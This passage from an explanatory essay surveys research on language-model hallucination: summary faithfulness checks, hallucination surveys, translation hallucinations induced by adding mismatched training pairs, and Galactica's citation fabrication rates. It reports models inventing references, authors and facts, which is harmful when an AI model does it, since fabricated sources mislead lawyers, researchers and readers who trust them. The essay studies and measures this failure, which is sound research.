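In an earlier attempt, Falke and colleagues used an entailment model to choose among 100 candidate summaries from one system, but the share of incorrect summaries rose from 26% to 29%. Part of the problem was that the models relied too heavily on words shared by the article and the summary. One article reported that the former home of Malcolm Fraser, an Australian prime minister, had opened for inspection. All five models the researchers tried gave at least a 96% probability to the statement that "the home was built for inspection". A BERT-based checker cut errors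 from 42% to 28% in a preliminary sample, but the researchers did not have it in time for the final test.

### Checking a summary with questions

FEQA, the method Durmus and colleagues proposed, uses questions to check a summary against the article. The program hides a name, date or other key phrase in a summary sentence and treats it as the correct answer. A second program writes a question with that answer, and a third answers the question using only the article. If the two answers differ, the summary has probably got that detail wrong. The score is the average match between the two sets of answers.

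One of their examples is the summary sentence "The world 's oldest person has died on March 5, 1898." The article gives that as her date of birth, and she had recently turned 117, so a question about when she died should get a different answer from the article than from the summary, or no answer. The error in another example would have been much harder for a reader to dismiss. The article said that the condition of the basketball player Lamar Odom was unknown, but the summary said he had been found dead in a helicopter crash.

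Durmus and colleagues report that FEQA was the only automatic measure they tried that tracked human judgements of faithfulness on XSum. However, Maynez and colleagues built a similar question-answering check for the same dataset, and its correlation with faithfulness was only 0.04. One of their examples, a summary that said a coal mine had collapsed "as a result of the loss of a coal mine", suggests why. The program asked what type of mine had collapsed, found "coal" in the article, and scored the answer as correct. Such a check depends heavily on whether the program asks about the part that is wrong, and when a summary is full of invented material, the questions themselves contain false premises. The two results are hard to reconcile without a direct comparison, but they give little reason to trust such a check by itself.

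### Some hallucinations are true

*Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (Cao, Dong and Cheung, 2021) examined individual details instead of whole summaries. It checked all 2,838 names, dates, numbers and similar items in 800 XSum summaries from BART, a newer system also trained on general text. The source articles supported 1,921 of these items. Another 441 were absent from the articles but true, 421 were absent and either false or impossible to confirm, and 55 misrepresented the articles.

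So about half of the added details were true. One article referred only to "Mr Juncker", and the summary correctly called him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. The two studies counted different things, which could account for the gap between this result and the 90% error rate from the year before. Maynez and colleagues would have classed a summary with one true addition and one false one as false, while Cao, Dong and Cheung would have counted one of each. BART may also have been more accurate than the earlier models.

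They had noticed that systems often gave invented details a low probability, and they built a detector on this. For a detail e in a summary, it compares two numbers:

prior = P(e | the rest of the summary)

posterior = P(e | the rest of the summary, the article)

If the article supports a detail, reading it should make the detail much more probable. If the probability is low without the article and hardly higher with it, the detail is probably a guess. "Jean-Claude" is different because the name is likely before "Juncker" even without the article. A simple classifier using these two probabilities, and whether the detail occurs in the article, correctly judged whether a detail was factual in 91% of cases, compared with 81% for checking only whether the words occur in the article. By 2021, researchers therefore had evidence that a system's own probabilities can help identify which details it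 invented.

### From summaries to references

A request for court decisions usually comes without a source document, so everything in the answer is extrinsic. Maynez and colleagues did not discuss references, but they wrote that open-ended generation, where a model continues a text, requires it to hallucinate, and that a summariser that does not use its document will behave in much the same way. They were thinking of tasks such as writing stories, where invention is welcome. A request for references is just as open-ended for the model, but the user expects facts.

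"Zac Goldwin" resembles the authors and titles of fabricated references because it begins with something real and continues with something that merely fits. The system made this mistake even though the name "Goldsmith" appeared several times in its input. If a model can get a name wrong when the right one is in the prompt, nobody should rely on names that it has to supply entirely from its training.

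Good writing did not indicate accuracy either. Annotators found incoherent wording in only 9.5% of the BertS2S summaries but hallucinations in 73.1%, and across all the summaries incoherence had almost no correlation with faithfulness (0.07). A reader who judged a summary by how well it was written would have missed most of the errors, and judging a citation by its formatting has the same problem.

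The hallucination rates in these studies can't be applied directly to references. The systems were small by the standards of 2022 and trained for a single task, in the case of XSum on examples from which they learned to add unsupported details. A summary also counted as hallucinated if one word was wrong, which in a reference would often mean a corrupted reference rather than a fabricated one. It is unclear whether the rate for references should be higher or lower. A summariser has to describe the article it is given, however obscure, whereas a model asked for a few papers on a broad topic can name famous ones. The model doesn't have that option when a lawyer needs a court decision on a narrow point.

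Of this work on summaries, the checking methods are the least applicable to fabricated references. Entailment tests and question-answering checks both need a document to compare with, so checking references would require a catalogue or a case database instead. The detector built by Cao, Dong and Cheung uses a detail's probability with and without the source article (the posterior and the prior). When there is no article, the two are the same number, and that number can be high for a false detail that sounds typical.

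By 2020, readers of the summarisation studies therefore had good reason to expect false names and dates in fluent machine-written text. They could not have used the studies to estimate what share of citations would be fake.

### Error rates in 2025 and 2026

Newer models still add unsupported statements when they are given the source. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025) describes FaithJudge, a test in which a language model checks other models' answers for hallucinations, using human-annotated examples as a guide. *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) lists hallucination rates from 6.26% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to 20.74% for Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. The rate was 15.85% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 16.05% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

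These rates are much lower than those of 2020, but the comparison is rough because the test also covers question answering and descriptions of data, and a machine gives the verdicts. Newer models have since overtaken those listed, and Vectara, which runs the leaderboard, has introduced a harder set of documents for later models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) compared human summaries with those of five models, from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Qwen and Kimi families, and still found hallucinated passages, which it lists beside the correct information.

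Measurement has improved less than the models have. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026) write in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization* that ROUGE remains the standard score. They also cite a real study by Maynez and colleagues for the finding that "over 30%" of summaries contain hallucinations, but the lowest figure in that study was 73.1%, more than twice as high.

Automatic checkers are still unreliable on the datasets from the early studies. *Layer-Resolved Optimal Transport for Hallucination Detection in NMT and Abstractive Summarization* (2026) reports results for MiniCheck, a small model that checks statements against a source document. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on faithful and unfaithful summaries, was 69.9% on the CNN and *Daily Mail* articles and 74.3% on XSum, compared with 50% for random guessing.

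## What the hallucination surveys gathered and left out

Researchers found errors in machine translations, descriptions of data tables and chatbots' replies that were like those in summaries. Three surveys collected this work before the end of 2022. In *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2021) covered only summaries and counted more than twenty studies from the previous three years. In February 2022, Ji and colleagues covered five tasks: summarising, conversing, answering questions in free text, describing data and translating. Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) covered a similar range in March in *Faithfulness in Natural Language Generation*.

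Ji and colleagues added a section on describing images to their survey later in 2022, and they extended the survey to large language models after that. The revised 2022 text cites work from as late as October but has no section on large language models. Later versions are not evidence of what researchers knew before ChatGPT.

Ji and colleagues define hallucination as output that is nonsensical or unfaithful to the source. Other researchers had shown that a language model could reproduce real email addresses and phone numbers from its training text. Ji and colleagues count this as hallucination because the details are not in the source the model was given. By the same rule, a correct reference that a model recalls from training counts as a hallucination, just as an invented one does.

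The surveys found no standard definition of hallucination for question answering. Researchers mostly treated world knowledge as the source, which would make an invented court case an intrinsic hallucination. If the source is instead a document the user supplied, the same case is extrinsic. The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations therefore didn't settle how to classify fabricated references.

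### Training data that says more than its source

Ji and colleagues trace hallucination to the data and to the way engineers train and run the model. The main fault in the data is that systems learn from pairs of texts in which the output contains information missing from the input. The BBC summaries and collections for turning tables into prose both had this fault. One of these collections, WikiBio, pairs the box of facts in a Wikipedia biography with the article's first sentence. The survey cites a study by Dhingra and colleagues, which found that 62% of these sentences contain information missing from the box.

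Li and colleagues give an example of the resulting errors. The table for Frank Lino had his date and place of birth and the caption "FBI surveillance photo", but no occupation, and the system described him as a criminal defense attorney. Biographies usually open with an occupation, so the system supplied one, and the caption probably led it to choose criminal law.

RotoWire, which Wiseman and colleagues introduced in 2017, pairs basketball statistics with written match reports. A later study found that the statistics supported only 60% of what the reports contained. In an example from Ji and colleagues' survey, the table gives the Houston Rockets 18 wins and 5 losses, but the generated report has "18-4". The report also claims that Houston had won six of its last seven games, which can't be checked against the table. Neither this survey nor the one by Li and colleagues gives an error rate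 from Wiseman's study. Li and colleagues report only that neural systems were still clearly less accurate than simple fill-in templates at stating the data.

In conversation data, the mismatch between source and text is partly deliberate. Researchers may give a chatbot a passage of background knowledge, but the people whose conversations it learns from also add their own opinions and facts. Ji and colleagues write that this inevitably leads to extrinsic hallucinations. They also note that researchers tolerated more invention in chatbots than in summaries or data reports, because a chatbot has to keep people interested. That tolerance is reasonable for small talk, but not when lawyers ask a chatbot for court decisions.

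Cleaner data does not eliminate hallucination. Parikh and colleagues had annotators remove unsupported statements from a collection of table descriptions, and found that systems still hallucinated when very little mismatch remained between the tables and their descriptions.

### Translations unrelated to the original

*Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) showed that translation systems could produce translations "completely untethered from the source material". It described a way to provoke such translations and found that many common designs were susceptible. Adding extra examples to the training data made these translations significantly less frequent.

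In *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, Raunak and colleagues (2021) investigated what causes hallucinations. One of their systems translated a German sentence about stricter controls as "blood alone moves the wheel of history" and followed it with similar text. Ordinary text rarely produces such output, so they had to induce it.

They trained systems on random portions of a collection of 160,000 sentence pairs. For each pair, they measured how much better the translation was when that pair had been in the training data. A large difference suggests that the system had memorised the pair. They then took the 100 most memorised sentences and 100 random others, and inserted a common word at the start of each, trying 30 words in turn. This produced hallucinations for 51 of the memorised sentences and only one of the others. With a cruder measure of memorisation,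 which recorded only whether the whole translation matched the expected one, the counts were 8 and 4.

In a second experiment, Raunak and colleagues deliberately added 21,000 mismatched German-English sentence pairs to the 160,000 pairs in the training data, and they tested each system on 21 German sentences. Without the mismatched pairs, none of the translations was a hallucination. When the mismatched pairs were all different, 7 were. When the pairs reused 21 English sentences across thousands of different German ones, the number rose to 9, and 8 translations repeated an English sentence from the training data word for word. A sentence about avoiding an unpleasant situation became "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this". Such output resembles a real court decision cited for an unrelated point.

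The test was small, at twenty-one sentences, and the two English-to-German counts were only 3 and 2. But the damage hardly changed the standard score, BLEU, in either translation direction. Like ROUGE, BLEU counts the words and phrases that a machine's version shares with a human one. It was 33.7 for the clean German-to-English system and between 33.3 and 34.0 for the spoiled ones. A system could therefore score well on BLEU and still fail badly on particular inputs.

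According to Ji and colleagues, hallucination is visible inside a translation system, which draws on the whole input sentence when it translates correctly but tends to concentrate on a single point in it when it hallucinates. It then writes mostly from what it has learned about the output language.

### Causes in training and decoding

Ji and colleagues list four ways the model itself can cause hallucination. One is learning false connections between parts of its training data, which can make it misread the input. Another is making errors in decoding, the step in which it chooses the words of its answer. If it draws on the wrong part of the input, it can mix up similar things. In one of their examples, the background passage named Roger Federer and Rafael Nadal, and the chatbot replied that it liked "Roger Nadal". Dziri and colleagues had also found that hallucination increased with a decoding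 method that picks at random from the few most probable tokens to make the output more varied.

The third cause is exposure bias. During training, the model predicts each token from the correct text so far, but when it writes, it continues from its own output. An early mistake can therefore lead to others, especially in long answers. There was some experimental support for this in translation, where Wang and Sennrich substantially reduced hallucinations by training systems on whole translations the systems had generated, scored against the correct ones. Exposure bias could help explain why an invented journal follows an invented title, but it doesn't explain the first mistake.

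The last cause is reliance on memory. Longpre and colleagues found that large models tend to rely more on what they learned in training than on the text they are given. This can contaminate a summary, which should draw only on the article. But when somebody asks for references and supplies no documents, a correct answer can come only from memory. Training a model not to use its memory would then remove the true references along with the false ones.

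The surveys don't estimate how much each cause of hallucination contributes, and most of their evidence comes from systems trained for a single task. Still, memory, randomness and compounding mistakes all apply to a model that writes references, and each had been described in print by 2022.

### Remedies that need a source

Most of the remedies in the surveys require a source text, as do the methods for checking summaries. SpanFact, a program that edits finished summaries, replaces doubtful names and dates with ones from the article. Huang and colleagues report that it corrected about 26% of the inconsistent summaries and damaged fewer than 1% of the consistent ones.

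Li and colleagues describe one system that didn't need a source document, a language model that Logan and colleagues built in 2019. It could copy names and dates from a database of facts. In a sentence about the video game *Super Mario Land*, for example, it could take the year 1989 from the database instead of predicting it. The model was significantly better at completing factual sentences, and people could change its answers by editing the database.

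Ji and colleagues argued that numbers needed particular care because most methods for reducing hallucination did not deal with them separately. In their hypothetical example, a summary gives the target oxygen level for COVID-19 patients as 82–86% when the source gives 92–96%, an error that could be fatal. The same weakness affects the years, volumes and page numbers in references.

Added facts were harder to prevent than distorted ones. Huang and colleagues found that existing remedies mainly addressed statements that contradicted the source and ignored those that added to it. They blamed the standard training method, which rewards likely text but cannot enforce a strict rule, such as that every name and quotation in a summary must appear in the article. It also cannot enforce the rule that every cited work must exist. Huang and colleagues were writing only about summaries, but no other survey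 came closer to explaining fabricated references.

### No mention of invented references

None of the three surveys discusses invented references, citations, web links or court cases. The word "reference" occurs throughout, but it nearly always means the human-written text that researchers compare with a system's output. Ji and colleagues mention web addresses when discussing automatic fact-checking, where a program might judge a real site's trustworthiness partly from the structure of its address. Their examples of danger are mostly medical, such as a mistranslated instruction for taking a medicine.

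The omission follows from the tasks that researchers had chosen to study. Li and colleagues distinguish open-ended tasks, such as writing essays and news articles, in which the model has to supply new content, from tasks such as translation and summarization, in which the input already contains everything the output needs. They write that the test for a generated news article is whether the facts in it exist or happened in the real world. An invented citation fails this test. But they limit their survey mainly to translation, summarization and similar tasks, because most of the research was on those.

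Ji and colleagues included question answering in their survey and called it under-explored. It had no automatic measure of hallucination, and the usual human checks covered only small samples. Most of the systems they describe first fetched documents and then wrote an answer from them. An exception was the language models that Lin and colleagues tested for truthfulness, using 817 questions in 38 categories. Larger models were more likely to repeat common falsehoods from the web, so increasing size alone was not a promising way to fix the problem. But repeating a popular myth is a different fault from inventing a source, and the survey does not connect the two.

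Ji and colleagues wrote that the study of extrinsic hallucination in chatbots that answer from memory alone was "of great value but still poorly investigated". ChatGPT answered from memory alone when it launched.

The surveys also include an example of a model answering a question that had no answer. When asked what was visible through the window in a picture, the model answered "A parking lot". The picture did not show the view, but the answer suited the scene. The example concerned images, so readers would have had to make the connection to legal research themselves.

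A careful reader of the surveys in December 2022 could have expected language models to invent references, because researchers had found invented content in every task they examined. But the surveys, like the summarisation studies, gave no basis for estimating how often this would happen, or whether the typical error would be a wrong year or a nonexistent work.

### A separate research topic by 2026

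Later researchers treat false references as a separate problem. *CITECHECK* (Khajavi, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) sorts references into exact matches, minor hallucinations and major hallucinations. Minor hallucinations are corrupted references, while major hallucinations are fabricated or too distorted for anyone to identify the intended work.

One reference-checking program searches scholarly databases for the closest real publication, then has a language model compare it with the reference and score the match from 0 to 10. The collection built for the project contains 982 physics references, of which 356 are correct, 300 corrupted and 326 fabricated. On the part held back for testing, the program classified 88.9% of references correctly, 5.7 percentage points more than the best general-purpose model given worked examples. A language model generated the false references on request, so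 the program may do better or worse on false references that arise by accident.

Khajavi and colleagues note that research on whether a source supports a claim generally assumes that the source exists. They cite six studies, the earliest from 2023, for the finding that language models fabricate or distort references.

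## The 2022 Galactica experiment on invented references

The surveys did not estimate how often models invent sources. Taylor, Kardas and colleagues (2022) measured this in *Galactica*, the paper that introduced the language model for science that Meta opened to the public two weeks before ChatGPT. They gave a model the names of several thousand machine-learning methods and datasets, asked for the paper behind each one, and counted how many of the papers it named did not exist. This seems to be the most direct count of fabricated references from before 2023.

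Meta wanted Galactica to do more than a search engine, which can find documents but cannot combine their contents. The training text came to 106 billion tokens, 83% of them from 48 million scientific papers. The team had only the abstracts for about 40 million of these papers, so most of the citations the model learned from were probably in the other 8 million. Taylor and colleagues selected the text for quality. They excluded journals from one large source if other papers rarely cited them or if their names contained a word such as "law", "history" or "politics".

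### Writing a citation as a title or as a code

A numbered citation identifies a source only within its own paper, so the team replaced each citation in the training text with an identifier that was the same in every paper, with a marker before and after it. A user could then type a sentence, add the opening marker and let the model fill in the source.

The Galactica researchers tried two kinds of identifier for cited papers. One was the paper's title followed by the first author's surname, and the other was a unique code of letters and digits. With the first kind, their processed copy of the 2017 paper "Attention Is All You Need" has the words "long short-term memory" just before the citation "Long Short-Term Memory, Hochreiter".

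A title consists of ordinary words, so the model can predict it partly from the sentence before it. That helps the model find the right title, but it also makes it easier to produce a plausible wrong one. A code is unrelated to the meaning of the sentence, so the model can only produce the right one from memory.

To compare the two, Taylor and colleagues trained two models with 6.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), one on titles and the other on codes. They took the names of 1,705 methods and 4,735 datasets from Papers with Code, a catalogue of machine-learning research whose team at Meta also built Galactica. Each prompt was a name followed by the opening marker. After "ResNet", a network for recognising images, the correct answer was "Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition, He".

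The Galactica researchers sorted the answers into correct, incorrect and hallucinated, without defining the last two. "Incorrect" presumably meant a real paper other than the right one, and "hallucinated" presumably meant an identifier that matched no paper in their collection. If so, a real title with one wrong word may have counted as hallucinated, although it would be a corrupted reference rather than a fabricated one. The fabrication rates may therefore be somewhat too high.

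### Fabrication by number of mentions

The test is useful because the team grouped the answers by mention count, the number of times the training text cites a paper. The table gives the results for the model that wrote titles, as percentages of the answers in each group.

| Mentions | Methods: correct | Methods: fabricated | Methods: wrong paper | Datasets: correct | Datasets: fabricated | Datasets: wrong paper |
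|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.8 | 54.5 | 31.7 | 1.4 | 62.5 | 36.1 |
| 2–4 | 30.4 | 38.6 | 31.1 | 5.0 | 59.2 | 35.8 |
| 5–9 | 36.3 | 29.5 | 34.2 | 15.4 | 49.7 | 34.8 |
| 10–24 | 43.0 | 15.8 | 41.2 | 25.7 | 36.8 | 37.5 |
| 25–49 | 53.4 | 8.7 | 37.9 | 44.6 | 27.4 | 28.0 |
| 50–99 | 64.8 | 9.9 | 25.3 | 58.6 | 17.7 | 23.6 |
| 100–499 | 64.6 | 8.3 | 27.1 | 65.5 | 6.7 | 27.8 |
| 500 or more | 78.6 | 0.0 | 21.4 | 81.8 | 6.1 | 12.1 |

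For papers with a single mention, the model invented a title for 54.5% of the methods and 62.5% of the datasets. The rate for methods fell to 15.8% at 10 to 24 mentions, 8.3% at 100 to 499, and zero at 500 or more. The rate for datasets fell more slowly. It was still above a third at 10 to 24 mentions and dropped below 10% only after 100. The Galactica paper does not explain the difference.

The share of references to real papers that were wrong changed much less. For methods, it stayed between 21% and 41% throughout, so extra mentions mostly turned fabrications into correct answers. Fabrications fell by 46 percentage points and correct answers rose by 40 between one mention and 25–49 mentions.

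The zero fabrication rate for methods with 500 or more mentions needs caution because the group may have been tiny. The percentages in that row are exactly what 11 correct answers and 3 wrong papers out of 14 would give. A model that fabricates 10% of the time would still produce no fabrications in about 23% of tests of 14 methods. The dataset figures in the same row fit a group of 33 with two fabrications.

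The test also does not prove that mentions alone made the difference. Frequently cited papers also tend to be older, and they appear in encyclopedias and lecture notes. Still, the dataset rate falls at every step of the table and the method rate at all but one, which is hard to attribute to chance. This pattern also roughly matches what the later theory of facts seen only once would predict, although that theory does not strictly cover references.

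The released Galactica models were trained on the whole collection about 4.25 times. If the test models were trained similarly, a citation that appeared only once in the collection came up about four times in their training, and they still usually failed to reproduce it.

### Codes produced real papers that were wrong

The model that wrote codes fabricated far less and was wrong far more often.

| Mentions | Methods: correct | Methods: fabricated | Methods: wrong paper | Datasets: correct | Datasets: fabricated | Datasets: wrong paper |
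|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 94.7 | 0.5 | 11.5 | 88.1 |
| 2–4 | 9.3 | 4.0 | 86.7 | 0.6 | 10.2 | 89.2 |
| 5–9 | 17.9 | 0.0 | 82.1 | 2.6 | 6.2 | 91.1 |
| 10–24 | 38.8 | 3.0 | 58.2 | 8.3 | 4.8 | 86.9 |
| 25–49 | 43.7 | 0.0 | 56.3 | 22.9 | 7.0 | 70.0 |
| 50–99 | 60.6 | 1.4 | 38.0 | 41.4 | 7.7 | 50.9 |
| 100–499 | 63.5 | 1.0 | 35.4 | 62.4 | 3.1 | 34.5 |
| 500 or more | 78.6 | 0.0 | 21.4 | 81.8 | 3.0 | 15.2 |

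Its fabrication rate never rose above 4% for methods or 11.5% for datasets. But for methods with one mention, 94.7% of its answers were real papers that were unrelated to the request, or at least did not introduce the method. The model that used titles gave more correct answers at every level below 500 mentions, and above that the two models did equally well.

Codes therefore mostly replaced invented titles with real papers that didn't support the claim. This may not be an improvement for the reader, since a mismatched real paper is harder to catch than an invented one. Taylor and colleagues chose titles for Galactica because they were more accurate overall.

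### The risk in a list of six references

People rarely ask for a single source. Suppose that a model writes a list of six references and that each is fabricated with the same probability, independently of the others. The list escapes only if all six are free of fabrication. At the rate for methods with one mention, the chance of at least one fabricated reference is

1 − (1 − 0.545)⁶ ≈ 0.99.

At the rate for methods with 100 to 499 mentions it is

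1 − (1 − 0.083)⁶ ≈ 0.41.

Even when every source is fairly well known, about two lists in five contain an invented reference. If a list has five well-known sources and one obscure one, the chance that it contains an invented reference is 1 − 0.917⁵ × 0.455, or about 70%.

The errors are unlikely to be independent, since a list on one narrow subject may consist entirely of works the model cites unreliably or entirely of works it cites reliably. This clustering lowers the chance that a list contains any fabrication. If all six references at the one-mention rate were either correct together or fabricated together, the chance would be 54.5%, but every reference in an affected list would be fabricated.

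### What the main results leave out

The body of the paper reports different tests, in which Galactica wrote titles and the team scored only whether each answer was right. The largest version, with 120 billion parameters, named the correct paper for 51.9% of 644 machine-learning concepts. For 110 concepts from other sciences, such as the Breit–Wigner distribution in physics, it scored 69.1%. In the hardest test, the prompt was a passage from a real paper that stopped just before a citation, and Galactica named the cited paper in 36.6% of 1,869 cases. The 6.7-billion-parameter version scored 32.0%, 60.0% and 23.0% on the same three tests.

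The scores in these tests give only an upper limit on fabrication, because an answer marked wrong could still name a real paper. In the last test, it could even be a suitable citation, since authors can often choose among several papers. For the 644 machine-learning concepts, the largest model fabricated at most 48.1% of its answers, and presumably far fewer.

The same scoring also made Galactica look better than it should have in a comparison with search. Taylor and colleagues ran conventional search programs on the same three tests, and the best of them found the correct paper 30.9%, 17.3% and 8.2% of the time. The team called Galactica's lead an important result and expected language models to become a valuable tool for exploring the literature. But the scoring counted only correct answers, so it treated all wrong answers alike. A search program's wrong answer still came from an index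 of references the team had collected, while Galactica's might be a title that nobody had ever written.

The paper also includes samples of Galactica's writing. An encyclopedia-style article on attention, a technique used in language models, ends with two real references, both among the most cited papers in the field. A sample literature survey credits multi-task learning to "Caruana, 2017". Rich Caruana's standard article on the subject appeared in 1997, so the year is probably a mistake.

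### A finding in an appendix

Readers could easily have missed the fabrication rates, which are in tables in appendix A.3, after the reference list. The main text mentions the problem in one sentence of section 3.1.2, on preparing the training text, where Taylor and colleagues write that titles are "more prone to hallucination error at lower scales", meaning in smaller models. The tables cover only the 6.7-billion-parameter size, so the paper gives no fabrication rate for the largest model and doesn't show how fast the problem shrinks as models grow.

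The Galactica paper's list of limitations does not include fabrication. In the entry on citations, the team notes only that Galactica still favours popular papers and that it "likely requires augmentation before being used in a production environment". Under future work, they write that developers need some way to verify that generated text is correct. The team also used Galactica to recommend missing citations for the paper itself.

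The model card was more direct. According to the copy in Hugging Face's *GALACTICA 120 B (huge)*, Galactica is often prone to hallucination, "especially for less popular and less cited scientific concepts", and this extends to predicting citations. The card adds that training on high-quality academic text doesn't prevent the problem, and it cautions against production use without safeguards. It fairly summarizes the appendix, without the numbers, but it was intended for researchers and developers who wanted to download the model.

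For anyone hoping to apply the rates to ChatGPT, the test has several limits:

- All the names came from machine learning, and the training text was almost entirely scientific.
- The opening marker forced the model to produce a citation, so it had no opportunity to decline. It was also not a chatbot, and people had not rated its answers to improve it.
- Each citation contained only a title and a surname, so the test says nothing about years, volumes or page numbers.
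- Every name had a real paper behind it, so the test doesn't cover requests for sources that don't exist.

Because of the last limit, the rates could be too low for some requests. They are probably too high for a model that can choose its own sources. The finding that carries over best is that a model is more likely to invent a reference when the real source appeared less often in the model's training data.

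### Three days online

Meta opened the public demo on 15 November 2022. Visitors could request literature reviews, encyclopedia articles, lecture notes and answers to questions, according to Ars Technica's *New Meta AI demo writes racist and inaccurate scientific literature, gets pulled* (2022). On the site, Meta described Galactica as "a new interface to access and manipulate what we know about the universe".

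Each result carried a warning in small print, quoted in AI Business' *Meta's Galactica AI Criticized as 'Dangerous' for Science*: "WARNING: Outputs may be unreliable! Language Models are prone to hallucinate text." The warning was well placed, next to the output, but its wording was much weaker, because a newcomer wouldn't know from "hallucinate text" that a cited paper might not exist. VentureBeat (2023) later remarked that the word "hallucinations" had not yet reached the mainstream. Meta's own researchers had measured how often Galactica made up references, and the warning could have included their findings.

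Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems in Germany, tried the demo on subjects he knew. He asked about building realistic 3D figures of clothed people from a single image or video. Galactica responded with a fictitious paper, with an address for its code, and credited it to Albert Pumarola, a real researcher at Meta. It credited another fictitious paper to Thiemo Alldieck, a real researcher at Google. Black predicted that the two men would collect citations for papers they had never written, and that other authors would then copy those citations, much as authors had copied the phantom reference to Van der Geer.

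Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of language models, judged 85% of Galactica's article about him to be false, according to The Decoder's *Danger to science* (2022). Another user got Galactica to write an encyclopedia entry about a fictional research paper called "The benefits of eating crushed glass".

Meta took the demo down on Thursday, 17 November, but left the models available for download. The blog AI Weirdness then asked a copy of one of the smaller versions for a citation for the first proven demonstration of room-temperature fusion, which has never happened. The model gave the year 1939, the name Weisberg and a book by Malkin, *A History of the Laser*. The book does not exist, and nobody had invented the laser by 1939. The appendix did not test requests like this, which have no true answer.

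The technology press reported on the invented papers in the week of the launch, with Vice writing that Galactica was "citing real authors for research papers that don't exist". This coverage appeared nearly two weeks before ChatGPT came out and more than three months before the lawyers filed their brief in *Mata*, but there is no reason to think that many lawyers read it.

### The replies of Galactica's defenders

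Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, was annoyed. "It's no longer possible to have some fun by casually misusing it," he wrote on Twitter. "Happy?" He argued that Galactica was a demo rather than a finished product, and compared it to a driving assistant, which helps a driver who is still in charge. The comparison is reasonable for drafting prose, where an author can see whether a sentence says what they intended, but it works less well for references, because an invented one looks real until somebody checks it. Black thought a notice about hallucinations was not enough, because the text would end up in real submissions anyway.

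A year later Joelle Pineau, a vice-president of AI research at Meta, told VentureBeat that Galactica had always been a research project, and that the gap between people's expectations and the state of the research was too large. She conceded that Meta had probably misjudged those expectations, but maintained that Galactica hallucinated less than other models because of its scientific training. The paper has some evidence for this, but only from a multiple-choice test of common misconceptions, in which the largest Galactica scored 26% and two bigger general models scored 21% and 19%. The team did not compare how often different companies' models fabricate references.

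Ross Taylor, the paper's lead author, was more self-critical. In a statement that Willison (2023) reposted, Taylor said that a team of eight had been overstretched and had released a demo of a base model "without checks". He said they had expected the criticism and had assumed in good faith that four disclaimers about hallucination would be enough. He also complained that journalists had tested the model outside its domain. That is true of the crushed glass example, but Black's questions were about computer vision, which is well within the model's domain.

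### Fabrication rates since 2022

Rao and Callison-Burch report that later studies found fabrication rates from 18% to 95%, depending on the model and on how the researchers asked. In 2023, Walters and Wilder found a rate of 18% for GPT-4 and 55% for GPT-3.5 on the same 42 topics. Two years later, Niimi found a similar rate of 17% for GPT-4.1, though his prompts and subjects were different.

The 55% for GPT-3.5 is almost identical to Galactica's 54.5% only by coincidence. GPT-3.5 could choose which works to cite on a topic, whereas Galactica had to name one particular paper, and its 54.5% applies only to papers with a single mention. Together, the results are evidence that fabrication on this scale was not unique to Galactica.

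By 2026, researchers were comparing many models at once. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* is one such study. Another, *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026), audits ten commercial models in four academic fields, running every prompt three times. Some of its prompts don't request citations. Earlier studies had always requested them, so they couldn't show whether models also invent references unasked. The Galactica test has the same limitation because of the opening marker. The audit starts from the premise that nobody could reliably predict which models, fields or prompts would produce more invented references.

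Invented references have also appeared in published papers. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) followed an earlier search by the same team, which flagged thousands of suspected fabrications in the open-access papers in PubMed Central, a large biomedical archive. In one paper on bladder surgery, 18 of the 30 references were fabricated. Many of the suspect references had identifiers that led to unrelated papers, as did the five references that Alkaissi and McFarlane got from ChatGPT in early 2023.

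Conference papers from 2025 also contain invented references, including the nonexistent watermarking article that Xu and colleagues found at NeurIPS. GPTZero, which makes software for detecting machine-written text, scanned papers from the same conference, and an employee checked every flagged citation by hand, according to Fortune (2026). Submissions to the main track had risen from 12,343 in 2023 to 21,575 in 2025, which left reviewers less time to check reference lists. Rao and Callison-Burch cite an analysis in which every hallucinated citation from NeurIPS 2025 was wrong in several fields, consistent with the earlier evidence that errors cluster.

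Counts of fabricated references in published papers need more care than counts from a model's direct output. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) withdraws an earlier finding that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers could not be traced. After a reader asked how that figure fitted with the other results, the authors found that their software had misread the PDF files. It had lost spaces, which broke genuine identifiers, and had mistaken fragments of tables for references to missing works. Even an accurate count of published fabrications cannot show how often models produce them, since authors may have removed an unknown number before submitting.

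### Whether the effect of mention count held up

The best later evidence comes from Niimi, who found that GPT-4.1 reproduced references more accurately for papers with more citations. Rao and Callison-Burch describe the relationship as log-linear, so accuracy rises by about the same amount each time the number of citations is multiplied by a given factor. The Galactica tables show a similar pattern. Each row covers a wider range than the one before, and the dataset score rises by less than 4 percentage points from the first row to the second, then by between 7 and 19 points at each later step.

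But Niimi's test cannot show that fabrication itself becomes rarer. GPT-4.1 chose its own papers, and an invented paper has no citation count, so his correlation covers only references that he could match to a real work. It shows that models corrupt references to famous papers less often. The older Galactica test is still the better evidence on fabrication, because its team fixed the right answer in advance and could place every fabrication in a row of the table.

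Based on that test, the effect therefore seems to hold in a later and much more capable model from another company. However, both studies drew on computer science, and references became dependable at different levels in each. Galactica's smaller model named the right paper about four times in five for papers with 500 or more mentions, while GPT-4.1 got almost every detail right only once a paper had roughly 1,200 citations. These figures measure different things, so neither is a safe threshold for other models.

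Mention count is also of little use as a warning sign, because users cannot see the training text. They could use a paper's citation count in Google Scholar as a rough substitute, but looking up the count would already show them whether the paper exists.

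## Remedies tested before 2023: human ratings, self-checks and looked-up sources

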